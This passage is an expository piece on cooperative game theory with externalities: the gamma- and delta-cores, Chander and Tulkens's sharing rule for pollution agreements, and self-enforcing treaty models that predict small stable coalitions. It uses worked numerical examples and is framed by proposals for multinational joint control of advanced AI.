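# Stable coalitions when outsiders are affected: the gamma-core, climate agreements and joint control of AI

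## What a coalition is worth when outsiders matter

Several governments or companies can agree to direct an advanced AI system together, although the system's behaviour will also affect people outside the agreement. Whether the agreement lasts depends on what its members could get by leaving. A member who leaves, alone or with a few others, is still affected by what the rest do next, so the value of leaving depends on their response as well as on the leavers' own resources. Economists encountered this problem in cartels and pollution treaties long before anyone proposed to govern an AI jointly. They study it as a problem of coalitions with externalities, which are effects of one group's actions on people outside the group.

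Fairly detailed plans for joint control of AI already exist. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a shared project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of computer chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project, earn returns on their shares, and ban the training of the most capable models anywhere else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) sets out a plan for a different group of countries, which it calls "bridge powers",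 with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

Suppose three of nine founders grow dissatisfied and consider building their own system. The other six might continue as one project, split into smaller groups, or each work alone. The three would probably fare differently in each case, and they have to decide before they know which will happen.

### Coalitions, worth and the core

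A party is an independent decision-maker, which can be a country, a firm or another principal of an AI (someone on whose behalf the AI acts). A coalition is a set of parties that choose their actions jointly. A party acting alone is a coalition of one, or singleton, and the coalition of all parties is the grand coalition. An outsider is a party not in the coalition under discussion. Ray and Vohra's survey *Coalition Formation* (2013) adds that a coalition coordinates its own members but deals with everyone else noncooperatively. It also sets enforcement aside by assuming that parties carry out the agreements they sign, so the open question is which agreements they would sign.

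The classical theory starts from the characteristic function, which assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), called its worth, equal to the total payoff the coalition can obtain for its members. One total is enough if the parties can make transfers, which are payments that move payoff between them without loss, because the members can then divide the total however they like. If transfers are impossible, the theorist has to track each member's payoff separately.

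The core consists of the divisions of the grand coalition's payoff that no smaller coalition can improve on by leaving. If party i receives xᵢ, the shares must add up to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition N, and the members of every smaller coalition S must together receive at least v(S). The concept goes back to Donald Gillies in 1953.

The core can be empty even when the grand coalition is the most productive arrangement. In a three-party example from Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, with numbers added here, a party alone makes nothing, any two make 60, and all three make 80. Each pair will leave the grand coalition unless its members receive at least 60 between them. Adding the three pairs' shares counts each party twice, so satisfying every pair takes at least 180/2 = 90. Only 80 is available, so some pair always has a reason to leave. Ray proves that, for identical parties,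 the core contains at least one division exactly when the grand coalition's payoff per head is at least as high as that of every smaller coalition.

### Why one number per coalition fails

The test requires v(S) to be a definite number, and with externalities it usually isn't. In *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017) give the example of treaties, where the participants' gain depends on whether the non-members form a union or act individually. They find the same dependence in company mergers, cartels and joint research ventures.

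John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who introduced the characteristic function in 1944, obtained a single number for a coalition's worth by assuming that the outsiders do it as much harm as they can. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, but in most other games the outsiders would have to hurt themselves to hurt the coalition. In a passage that Ray quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that the wish to harm the coalition "is by no means obvious", and they justify the assumption by its success in examples. Robert Aumann's alpha and beta assumptions of 1959 also have the outsiders do their worst, and differ from each other only in whether the coalition must choose its actions before or after it knows the outsiders' actions.

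Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced the single number for each coalition with a partition function. A partition is a division of all the parties into coalitions, and a partition function gives each coalition's worth in every partition that contains it. The worth of coalition S in partition P is written v(S, P). If, for every S, v(S, P) is the same in all partitions that contain S, there are no externalities and a characteristic function is enough. Otherwise, the worths must be listed by partition. Four parties can form 15 different coalitions, so a characteristic function for them has 15 entries. A partition function has 37, because each singleton can face five different arrangements of the other three parties and each pair can face two arrangements of the other two.

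A market with a few sellers makes the difference concrete. In an example from the survey by Ray and Vohra, firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. A cartel behaves like a single firm. If there are m independent sellers, each of them earns

(A − c)² / (b(m + 1)²),

where c is the cost of a unit and A and b describe demand. The number of firms inside a cartel does not appear in the formula at all. Let (A − c)²/b equal 144 and take three firms. As competitors they earn 9 each. As one cartel they earn 36, or 12 each. If one firm leaves the cartel and the other two stay together, there are two sellers with 16 each, and the leaver has all of its 16 to itself. So the firm that gives up a share of 12 ends with 9 or with 16, and which of these it gets is up to the other two.

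Theorists usually derive a partition function from a game in which parties choose actions. The members of each coalition choose the actions that are best for them as a group. The theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium between coalitions, where no coalition could do better by changing its actions while the others keep theirs. Each coalition's worth in that partition is its payoff in the equilibrium. Ray and Vohra point out that outsiders then influence a coalition only through how they group themselves. They cannot choose actions that harm themselves in order to punish a party that leaves.

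### Four parties and a shared danger

The example that follows comes from Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, who apply it to regions that control pollution. The danger could as well be an unsafe AI system, and the effort could be work on testing it. There are four identical parties. Each chooses an effort q, gains the total effort of all four, and pays q²/2 for its own:

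payoff = (sum of all four efforts) − q²/2.

A party that acts alone gains 1 from each further unit of its effort. At effort level q, a further unit costs q, so the party stops at q = 1. In a coalition of size s, a further unit of effort by any member is worth 1 to each of the s members, or s in total, so each member continues until q = s. Each member of a pair chooses 2, each member of a trio 3, and each member of the grand coalition 4. A coalition of size s supplies s² units of effort in all.

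These effort choices do not depend on what anyone outside the coalition does, because the benefits are additive. This makes the example convenient, since the partition determines the efforts and a party is uncertain only about who will join whom.

If the players split into a trio and a singleton, the trio supplies 9 units and the singleton 1, so each player gains 10. Each member of the trio supplies 3 units, which reduces its payoff by 3²/2 = 4.5, to 5.5. The singleton's 1 unit reduces its payoff by 0.5, to 9.5. The same calculation gives the payoffs for the other partitions, assuming that members of a coalition share equally.

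| Partition | Total effort | Payoff per party | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| A pair and two singletons | 6 | 4 in the pair, 5.5 for each singleton | 19 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| A trio and a singleton | 10 | 5.5 in the trio, 9.5 for the singleton | 26 |
| All together | 16 | 8 | 32 |

The grand coalition produces the largest total of any arrangement, 32, and gives each party more than twice what it gets when all act separately.

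The example also shows why a party might stay out. A party that remains alone always makes an effort of 1, but its payoff rises from 3.5 to 5.5 when two of the others merge, and to 9.5 when the third joins them. Similarly, a pair's worth rises from 8 to 12 when the other two parties form their own pair. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) defines a positive externality as one where a merger of other coalitions raises a coalition's worth. With a negative externality, the merger lowers it, as when two rivals join forces in a contest for a single prize.

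Bystanders can even gain more than the parties that merge. When two of four separate parties form a pair, each of the two gains 0.5, going from 3.5 to 4, while each party that stayed out gains 2. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) name agreements on public goods and output cartels as typical cases of positive externalities, and observe that parties in such cases have an incentive to free-ride, which means benefiting from a coalition's efforts without joining it.

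### What a leaver can expect

If all four parties are together, each gets 8. A party that leaves gets 3.5 if the remaining three separate, 5.5 if two of them stay together, and 9.5 if all three do, so it gains by leaving only if the other three stay together. The table gives all these payoffs, but we cannot tell from it whether the equal division belongs to the core, because "what a party could get by leaving" is undefined until we specify how the others respond. Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, wrote that the behaviour of the non-members had long been "a major unsolved problem" for economies of this type.

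Two simple specifications go back to Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*. Under the gamma assumption, when a coalition leaves, the remaining parties split into singletons and each acts for itself. Under the delta assumption the remaining parties stay together as one coalition. Either assumption selects one partition for each departing coalition and so turns the partition function back into a characteristic function, for which the core is well defined. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) contains the conditions in compact form. A division of the grand coalition's payoff lies in the gamma-core if, for every coalition S,

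sum of the shares in S ≥ v(S, {S} ∪ [N∖S]),

where [N∖S] stands for the outsiders as singletons. For the delta-core one replaces [N∖S] by a single coalition that contains all the outsiders.

In the four-party example, an equal division gives each party 8 and easily meets the gamma condition, so it is in the gamma-core. A party that left alone would get only 3.5, each member of a departing pair would get 4, and each member of a departing trio would get 5.5. No division meets the delta condition, because each party can claim 9.5 under it, and the four claims add up to 38 when there are only 32 to divide.

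Transfers do not solve this problem. The other three members could pay one party enough to raise its payoff to 9.5 and keep 7.5 each, but then any of those three could get 9.5 by leaving. Larger departures do not threaten the coalition under either assumption, because a pair that leaves gets at most 6 per member and a trio at most 5.5. In this example, the two assumptions lead to different results only when one party leaves alone.

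Under this payoff rule, the disagreement appears only with at least four parties. With three, each gets 4.5 in the grand coalition. A party that leaves alone gets 2.5 if the other two separate and 4.5 if they stay together, so it never gains by leaving. In other models, three parties are enough. In the three-firm cartel, the firm that left gained when the other two stayed together. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) models three countries that pollute a common environment. Each gets 1/3 when all cooperate, and one that leaves gets 3/8 if the other two stay together but nothing if they separate.

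With positive externalities, gamma is the most pessimistic assumption a leaver can make about how the outsiders will group themselves, and delta is the most optimistic; with negative externalities the reverse is true. Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues (2016), in *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms*, generalise this by constructing two characteristic functions from one partition function. The pessimistic function takes each coalition's lowest worth over all partitions and the optimistic one takes the highest, and the two can have different cores. Gamma's pessimism is milder than the older kind, in which outsiders act to harm the leaver. Chander stresses that gamma's pessimism concerns which coalitions will form, and that the outsiders still choose the actions that are best for themselves. In the four-party example, a lone party gets 3.5 if the outsiders merely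 separate, but 0.5 if they try to harm it by contributing no effort.

A party considering leaving may be unsure how the others will respond. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each coalition assign probabilities to the partitions it might face, with gamma and delta as the limiting cases in which one partition has probability one. If a party in the four-party example thinks the other three will stay together with probability p and otherwise separate completely, it expects 3.5 + 6p from leaving, which exceeds its equal share of 8 only if p is above three quarters. A party that gives equal weight to each of the five ways the others could arrange themselves expects 5.9 from leaving, so it stays. In this example, the equal division can survive considerable doubt about the gamma assumption. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do not require a leaver's beliefs to match what the outsiders then do.

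If one of the four parties leaves, it is hard to predict what the other three, now the outsiders, would do. They get 5.5 each if they stay together and 3.5 each if they separate, so staying together seems better for them. But if a party could count on the others staying together after it left, each of the four would want to be the one who leaves.

Chander and Tulkens nevertheless defend the gamma assumption. They use it to prove that, for a class of pollution problems, the grand coalition can divide its total payoff so that no smaller coalition could do better on its own. They therefore think an agreement that includes everyone can last. Economists who study self-enforcing treaties, including Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, assume instead that when one member leaves, the others stay together. The leaver still benefits from their efforts, and these economists conclude that only small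 coalitions last. Ray and Vohra object to assuming any response in advance. They argue that the remaining parties will organise themselves in their own interest and that a leaver can foresee this, so the theory should derive the response. In their model, full cooperation can depend on the number of parties.

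## The gamma-core: why everyone may stay in

Chander and Tulkens developed the gamma-core in papers on international pollution published between 1992 and 1997. They had to decide what a departing group of countries should expect from everyone else. Earlier economists had mostly made one of two assumptions, and Chander and Tulkens found both implausible.

An example with three parties shows what was wrong with them. As in the four-party game, making an effort of q reduces a party's own payoff by q²/2, and everyone benefits from the total effort. But each unit of effort, whoever makes it, is now worth 1 to party 1, 2 to party 2 and 3 to party 3. Without an agreement, each party raises its effort until any more would lower its own payoff, so the efforts are 1, 2 and 3. The total effort is 6, and the payoffs are 5.5, 10 and 13.5. If all three act as one, a unit is worth 6 to the group and each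 party makes an effort of 6. The total effort rises to 18 and the sum of payoffs from 29 to 54.

### Outsiders who never react, and outsiders who attack

The first assumption is that outsiders keep their actions unchanged. It underlies the strong Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no coalition can gain by changing its own actions while everyone else's stay the same. Suppose the three parties are making their joint effort of 6 each and party 1 considers cutting its own to 1. If the others kept to 6, the total would be 13 and party 1 would get 12.5. By the same reasoning, party 2 could expect 26 and party 3 could expect 40.5. These three amounts add up to 79, but only 54 is available.

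Chander and Tulkens prove that their pollution model has no strong Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium would have to be efficient, and no single country could want to depart from it. Only the outcome without an agreement meets the second condition, and it is inefficient. They add that outsiders have no reason to carry on unchanged. Parties 2 and 3 made an effort of 6 because a unit was worth 6 to the group. Once party 1 has left, a unit is worth only 5 to the two of them, even if they stay together, so they would do less.

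The second assumption, which underlies Aumann's alpha and beta cores, is that outsiders do the departing coalition as much harm as they can. To harm party 1 as much as possible, parties 2 and 3 would stop all effort. Party 1 would then get 0.5 instead of 5.5, a loss of 5. The other two would get 2 and 3 instead of 10 and 13.5, a combined loss of 18.5. Chander and Tulkens ask why the outsiders should behave in this extreme way, and why a coalition thinking of leaving should expect them to.

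If members who leave expect this much harm, almost any division looks stable. Karl-Göran Mäler's 1989 model of acid rain set no upper limit on emissions, so the remaining countries could do unlimited damage to any coalition that left. Every efficient outcome was therefore in the core, and Mäler concluded that the core was useless for studying such negotiations.

Under the gamma assumption, outsiders react, but not to do harm. *Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander 2010) later described this as noncooperation, "but not to war". It extended the idea from pollution to strategic games in general and proved that a coalition's worth is never lower under the gamma assumption than under the alpha or beta assumption. The gamma-core is therefore never larger than the other two. With two firms in a market, the alpha and beta cores contain every division of the monopoly profit that leaves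 neither firm with a loss, because each firm can drive the other's profit to zero. In the cartel example, where a monopoly earns 36 and each of two competitors earns 16, the gamma-core guarantees each firm at least 16.

### Output, emissions and damage

In Chander and Tulkens's model, country i produces an output gᵢ(pᵢ) when it emits pᵢ units of pollution. Further emissions raise output, but by less and less, and beyond some level they add nothing. Damage depends only on the total emissions of all countries. A country's payoff is what it consumes minus the damage it suffers:

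payoffᵢ = xᵢ − dᵢ(p₁ + … + pₙ).

Consumption xᵢ equals output unless countries make transfers. The three-party game is a case of this model. In that game, effort is a reduction in emissions from the level at which further emissions would add nothing to output, and q²/2 is the output lost through that reduction.

Let πᵢ be country i's marginal damage, the harm it suffers from one more unit of emissions. Without an agreement, each country emits until the output from one more unit equals its own marginal damage πᵢ. Chander and Tulkens call this the disagreement equilibrium and show that there is exactly one. For efficiency, each country should instead stop where the output from one more unit equals π_N, the sum of all countries' marginal damages.

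Each country's emissions are the same in every efficient outcome of this model, because a unit of consumption is worth the same to everyone and so transfers never change how much pollution is worthwhile. The countries can therefore settle how much to emit first and negotiate separately over who pays.

### When only some of the parties cooperate

Chander and Tulkens call the equilibrium between a departing coalition S and outsiders who act singly a partial agreement equilibrium with respect to S.

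They prove that, compared with having no agreement, outsiders in this equilibrium emit no less and total emissions are no higher. If the total did rise, each country's marginal damage would be at least as high as before. Outsiders would then have no reason to emit more, and members would have reason to emit less, because they now count one another's damage as well as their own. The total therefore could not have risen.

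When a coalition of two or more cuts its emissions, outsiders may emit more, because further pollution may do less harm in a cleaner environment. Their extra emissions can cancel part of the coalition's cuts, but never all of them.

In the three-party game a unit of effort is always worth the same, so outsiders do not change their behaviour. If parties 1 and 2 cooperate, each makes an effort of 3, because a unit is worth 3 to them together. Party 3 continues with its own effort of 3, so the total rises from 6 to 9 and Party 3's payoff rises from 13.5 to 22.5. Chander and Tulkens describe such gains as a form of free riding. They recognise the temptation to stay out, but claim that a party cannot count on having a coalition to free-ride on once it has left.

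### The sharing rule

Efficient effort is not enough to keep everyone in. If all three parties make an effort of 6 and no one pays anyone, they get 0, 18 and 36. Party 1 would get 5.5 without an agreement, so the others have to compensate it.

Chander and Tulkens propose that each country keep the output it would have had without an agreement, and then pay a share of the total cost of the further cuts. Its share is proportional to its marginal damage. If p̄ stands for emissions without an agreement and p* for efficient emissions, country i consumes

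xᵢ = gᵢ(p̄ᵢ) − (πᵢ/π_N) × [sum of all gⱼ(p̄ⱼ) − sum of all gⱼ(pⱼ*)],

with marginal damages measured at the efficient level. The square bracket is the output that all the countries together give up when they move from no agreement to efficient emissions. The shares πᵢ/π_N add up to one, so the transfers balance.

Without an agreement, the parties in the example spend 0.5, 2 and 4.5 on their efforts, or 7 in all. Under the agreement each spends 18, or 54 in all, so the agreement adds 47 to the total cost. Party 1 bears a sixth of the added cost (7.83), party 2 a third (15.67) and party 3 half (23.5). Party 1 gets a benefit of 18 from the total effort. Subtracting the 0.5 it would have spent anyway and its 7.83 share leaves 9.67. The same calculation leaves party 2 with 18.33 and party 3 with 26. Compared with the joint effort without payments, party 3 pays 10, of which party 1 receives 9.67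 and party 2 receives 0.33.

So party 3, which suffers most from pollution, pays the others to clean up. It also gains the most from the agreement, which makes this less unfair than it may seem. The three payoffs rise by 4.17, 8.33 and 12.5, a ratio of 1 : 2 : 3. When marginal damages are constant, the rule always divides the gain in proportion to each party's marginal damage.

Another useful property of the rule is that all the parties want the same total effort, 18, because each party's share of the added cost equals its share of the benefit. That share is a sixth for party 1 and half for party 3. Economists call this kind of arrangement a ratio equilibrium.

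The proof depends on measuring the cost from countries' output without an agreement. Chander and Tulkens also considered measuring it from the output countries would have if they ignored pollution entirely. In the example this would give 9, 18 and 27, which is also in the gamma-core, but they could not prove that this holds in general.

To check the rule, we compare what each coalition receives under it with what it would be worth after leaving.

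| Coalition that leaves | Effort per member | Total effort | Worth after leaving | Payoff under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 9.67 |
| Party 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18.33 |
| Party 3 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 26 |
| Parties 1 and 2 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| Parties 1 and 3 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 35.67 |
| Parties 2 and 3 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 44.33 |

No coalition gains by leaving, so the division is in the gamma-core. In the four-party game, the same rule gives each party 8, the equal division we already know is in the gamma-core. Each party's effort without an agreement costs 0.5, and the agreement adds 30 to the total cost, or 7.5 per party. Subtracting these from each party's benefit of 16 leaves 16 − 0.5 − 7.5 = 8.

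### Why the rule works

Chander and Tulkens prove that when marginal damages are constant, no coalition can gain by leaving, regardless of how many countries there are or how much they differ. They prove this by applying the sharing rule a second time, starting from the situation that would exist after a coalition had left. We can follow the argument for the case where parties 2 and 3 leave.

After they leave, each makes an effort of 5 and party 1 still makes an effort of 1. The coalition is worth 30. The three efforts cost 25.5 in total (12.5, 12.5 and 0.5). Members of a coalition take each other's damage into account, so they always give up at least as much output as they would without an agreement. The outsiders give up exactly as much as before.

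Now suppose that everyone returns to the efficient level from there and shares the remaining cost, 54 − 25.5 = 28.5, by the same rule. Party 1, the outsider, starts from the same output as without an agreement, but there is less cost to share. Its share is 4.75 instead of 7.83, so it gets 12.75 instead of 9.67. In general, no outsider is worse off under this second division than under the original one.

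The coalition prefers the second division to staying out. Its members together suffer five sixths of the damage, so they receive five sixths of the benefit from the remaining cuts and bear five sixths of the cost. The cuts are worth making as a whole because each prevents at least as much damage as it costs in output. Parties 2 and 3 therefore move up from 30 to 41.25.

Both divisions share the same total of 54. Party 1 gets at least as much in the second division as in the original, so parties 2 and 3 together get no more in the second (41.25) than in the original (44.33). Even 41.25 is more than the 30 they could get by leaving. Chander and Tulkens argue by contradiction that if some coalition could gain by leaving, the payoffs in the second division would add up to more than the largest possible total.

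The proof uses the gamma assumption to ensure that the outsiders begin the second division with as much output as they would have had without any agreement. If several of them stayed together after the coalition left, they would make larger cuts and begin with less output. They could then end up worse off than under the original division, and the comparison would fail.

### Damages that grow with pollution

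The damage from each extra unit of pollution is often not constant, and may rise with the total. If it does, cuts by some countries lower the marginal damage for all. A country that joins a coalition then has a reason to emit less, because it now counts its partners' damage, and a reason to emit more, because each unit harms it less. It could end up emitting more than it would without an agreement, and the proof depends on members not doing so.

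Chander and Tulkens give two conditions, either of which rules this out. The first is that marginal damages do not fall "too much" between the disagreement equilibrium and the efficient outcome. For any coalition of two or more countries, the members' marginal damages at the efficient outcome must add up to at least the marginal damage of any single member at the disagreement equilibrium. The second is that all countries value the environment identically, though their production functions may differ. In earlier versions of the paper, Chander and Tulkens assumed identical production functions instead, which they corrected in a footnote to the published version of 1997.

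The second condition matters for the dispute with the theorists of self-enforcing treaties. Mäler, Scott Barrett, and Carraro and Siniscalco had reached pessimistic conclusions about full cooperation in models with identical countries. Chander and Tulkens reached the opposite conclusion for identical countries too, so differences between countries cannot explain the disagreement.

Neither condition is needed to guarantee that the gamma-core is not empty. *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game* (Helm, 2001) proves this using only standard convexity assumptions, which mean roughly that each further cut in emissions reduces output by more and prevents less damage than the one before. The proof shows that the game is balanced, an approach that Chander and Tulkens had tried without success.

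Balancedness is a test of whether the claims of overlapping coalitions fit within the available total. Each coalition gets a weight, chosen so that for every party, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to one. If the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths is at most the grand coalition's payoff for every such set of weights, the core contains at least one division. In the example, each party belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of one half. The weighted sum is then (18 + 24 + 30)/2 = 36, which is below the grand coalition's 54. When each of the three pairs could make 60 and all three parties together only 80, the same sum was 90 and the core was empty. A balancedness proof shows that a stable division exists but doesn't identify one, so the sharing rule is still useful for setting the payments.

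Others have since extended the result. Flåm (2002), in *Balanced Environmental Games*, allowed pollution to affect production as well as well-being and computed a division in the core from shadow prices, the value of one more unit of each pollutant at the optimum. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, studied games in which players differ and each player's payoff depends on its own action and the sum of everyone's actions. In *On the core of economies with multilateral environmental externalities* (2021), Stamatopoulos dropped the assumption that outsiders would certainly separate, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later did, and derived conditions under which the core is still not empty. Chander also showed that the gamma-core of a market with a few sellers is never empty, and inferred that the industry would become a monopoly unless the law prevented it.

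### Choosing among stable divisions

The gamma-core usually contains many divisions. In the three-party game, party 1 can receive anything from 5.5 to 24 and party 3 anything from 13.5 to 36, if the others' payoffs are set suitably. The parties can therefore all accept that a stable agreement exists and still disagree strongly about which one to sign.

Fan and Wang (2025), in *The w-value*, propose using a market in emission permits to select one division. Each party receives as many permits as it would have emitted without an agreement. For each unit it emits below its permits, it earns the permit price, which equals the sum of all parties' marginal damages. For each unit by which total emissions fall, it pays its own marginal damage, which is what the reduction is worth to it. The payments cancel out because the parties' marginal damages add up to the permit price. A party's w-value is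 its payoff after these payments.

The formula gives a very different result from Chander and Tulkens's rule. Fan and Wang assume that marginal damage rises with pollution. It does not in the three-party game, but we can still calculate the payments there. Party 1 reduces its emissions by 5 units more than it would without an agreement, sells these reductions at 6 each, and pays 1 for each of the 12 units by which total emissions fall. Its payoff rises from 0 to 18. Parties 2 and 3 also get 18 each. This division is in the gamma-core too, since a single party needs at most 13.5 and a pair at most 30. But the market favours the parties that would otherwise do least to reduce pollution. Measured from no agreement, party 1 gains 12.5 and party 3 only 4.5, almost the reverse of their gains under Chander and Tulkens's rule, which favours the parties that suffer most from pollution.

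Fan and Wang also argue that the w-value is the only division that can last, because a party with less than its w-value share would withdraw and wait for the others to offer that share. This argument requires more than the gamma assumption. Under the sharing rule party 1 gets 9.67 rather than 18, but if it withdraws it gets only 5.5 until a new agreement is reached, and party 3 has a strong incentive to hold out for its 26.

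Fan and Wang's own numerical example, with four unlike parties, is more informative. Emissions total 1.38 without an agreement and 0.45 at the optimum, and the sum of payoffs rises from 24.3 to 33.5. Party 4's marginal damage falls from about 5.7 to 0.6 as emissions fall to the optimum. When it cooperates with party 1 alone, it emits almost twice as much as it would without an agreement. Chander and Tulkens's first condition excludes this case. Fan and Wang compare the w-value with the worth of every coalition and find that none gains by leaving. Chander and Tulkens's rule, applied to the same figures, gives the four parties payoffs of about 15.8, 4.9, 3.9 and 9.0. No coalition gains by leaving under this rule either, although their theorem does not cover the case.

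Fan and Wang also list the payoffs for all fifteen ways in which the four parties could group themselves, and these show how much depends on the gamma assumption:

| Party that leaves | w-value | Payoff if the other three separate | Payoff if the other three stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.58 | 14.62 | 15.08 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 2.56 | 6.09 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 8.74 | 6.78 | 10.81 |

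Every party loses by leaving if the others then separate, but three of the four gain by leaving if the others stay together. Fan and Wang adopt the gamma assumption, that the remaining parties separate, because it suits treaties that countries are free to leave and because deriving the remaining parties' response would be too laborious in their model. Neither reason is evidence that those parties would separate.

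The three-party game is less sensitive to whether the remaining parties stay together after one leaves. If party 1 leaves and the other two stay together, party 1 gets 10.5, slightly more than the 9.67 it receives under the sharing rule. Parties 2 and 3 would still lose by leaving. The others could keep party 1 in by giving it a little more, and a division such as 11, 18.5 and 24.5 is stable in either case. No such adjustment is possible in the four-party game.

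Chander and Tulkens recognised in 1997 that their assumption makes a departing coalition pessimistic. They noted that the core might well be empty if all the outsiders formed one coalition. They claimed to have shown that free riding is deterred if the outsiders break up into singletons. They returned to the case for full cooperation in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (2006), and Chander has argued that splitting up is the best response for those who remain.

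The literature review *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same disagreement. Like gamma-core theorists, theorists of self-enforcing treaties assume that a coalition acts as one and outsiders act alone, so both schools calculate the same emissions and payoffs for a given coalition. They disagree only about whether the rest of the grand coalition breaks up after a member leaves. Chander and Tulkens assume that it does, which deters members from leaving without any threat of punishment.

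## Self-enforcing agreements: why only a few may stay in

States that break treaties are hard to punish. An injured country can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a penalty (Barrett 1995, *The economics of international agreements*). A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to stay in, given what it expects to happen if it leaves.

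Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco doubt that one departure would cause the general collapse that Chander and Tulkens expect. Without that collapse, a member of a large agreement usually does better by leaving.

### A test borrowed from cartels

The standard test of whether a treaty will last comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). The paper studies an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the others take that price as given and sell as much as they like. Cartel members restrict their output to keep the price up, so the firms outside earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect every kind of encouragement from other firms except their participation.

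A cartel can still last under these conditions, because a firm that leaves lowers the price at which it will have to sell. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving alone, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining alone. Both tests assume that everyone else stays put. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some cartel always passes both. If a cartel starts with one firm and others join one at a time until the next one would not gain by joining, the last firm to join has no reason to leave and no other firm wants to come in.

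In their numerical example, the stable cartel has exactly three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With four firms, and profits scaled so that each earns 125 under competition, the members of a three-firm cartel earn 145 each and the outsider earns 169. A member would earn only 142 if it left, and the outsider would earn only 167 if it joined, so no firm gains by switching.

Carraro and Siniscalco applied the test to pollution treaties in a 1993 paper, reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research foundation FEEM. Barrett (1994) did the same in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) explicitly state the premise that a country that leaves assumes the other members will remain. In their 1993 paper, they do not expect the others to retaliate by polluting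 more, because emission cuts often involve investments that cannot be reversed, and extra pollution would harm the countries that produced it and could not be aimed at the leaver alone.

The remaining members still do a little less than before, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit.

### The limit of three

The example in Barrett's FAO report is the four-party game from the first section, with any number of countries. Let there be n parties, of which s form a coalition. Each member makes an effort of s and each outsider an effort of 1, so the total effort is s² + n − s. The payoffs are

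member: P(s) = s²/2 + n − s

outsider: Q(s) = s² + n − s − 1/2.

A member that leaves a coalition of s becomes an outsider to a coalition of s − 1. Staying pays if P(s) is at least Q(s − 1), which simplifies to

s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0, or (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0.

This holds only if s is 1, 2 or 3. The number of parties, n, cancels out, so the limit is the same for four parties as for 200.

A member that leaves a coalition of s members cuts its own effort by s − 1, and each of the s − 1 remaining members cuts its effort by 1. The leaver therefore loses 2(s − 1) units of benefit and saves (s² − 1)/2 in cost. In a coalition of three, the loss and the saving are both 4. In a coalition of four, the loss is 6 and the saving is 7.5, and in a coalition of 100 they are 198 and 4,999.5. The saving outgrows the loss because it rises with the square of the coalition's size, while the loss rises roughly in proportion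 to the size.

An outsider gains 0.5 by forming a pair with a single party, gains nothing by joining a pair, and loses by joining a larger coalition. Pairs and trios therefore both pass the test. Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins, so the stable size is three.

With four parties, each member of a trio gets 5.5 whether it stays or leaves. The outsider has 9.5 and would get only 8 by joining. A trio achieves a good deal among four parties, but very little among 100:

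| Number of parties | Sum of payoffs, all separate | One trio | All together | Share of the possible gain that a trio achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 32 | 67% |
| 10 | 95 | 143 | 500 | 12% |
| 100 | 9,950 | 10,538 | 500,000 | 0.12% |

Among 100 parties, a coalition of three raises total effort from 100 to 106, while full cooperation would raise it to 10,000. Each coalition member gets a payoff of 101.5 and each outsider gets 105.5. If all 100 cooperated, each would get 5,000.

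It is also unclear which parties would form the trio, since each would rather be outside. Carraro and Siniscalco compare this to the game of chicken, because every country wants an agreement but wants others to make it, and if they all hold out, there is no agreement.

The exact number depends on the model. Barrett gets two under one alternative description of costs and benefits and zero under another. Grabisch and colleagues cite a proof that the limit is four when benefits and damages are both quadratic. Carraro and Siniscalco find that stable coalitions are even harder to form when outsiders respond to a coalition's cuts by emitting more, which they do not do in the running example.

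Allowing several agreements at once helps somewhat. Carraro and Siniscalco report that if countries are identical and do not react to one another's efforts, one possible outcome is that they form separate groups of three. With 100 countries, 33 such groups and one country on its own would supply 298 units of effort, compared with 106 under a single agreement. That is still only 3% of what full cooperation would supply.

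### Large agreements that achieve little

Many treaties have far more than three members. Barrett's explanation is that many countries will sign a treaty that requires little beyond what they would have done anyway.

In one version of Barrett's model, extra effort becomes less valuable as total effort rises. The stable agreement can have any number of members, from none to all. But when there are many countries, most sign only if full cooperation would be barely better than no agreement. One country's departure makes little difference to the rest, so they have little reason to change their own efforts in response. Their response will therefore not deter a country that would save a lot by leaving.

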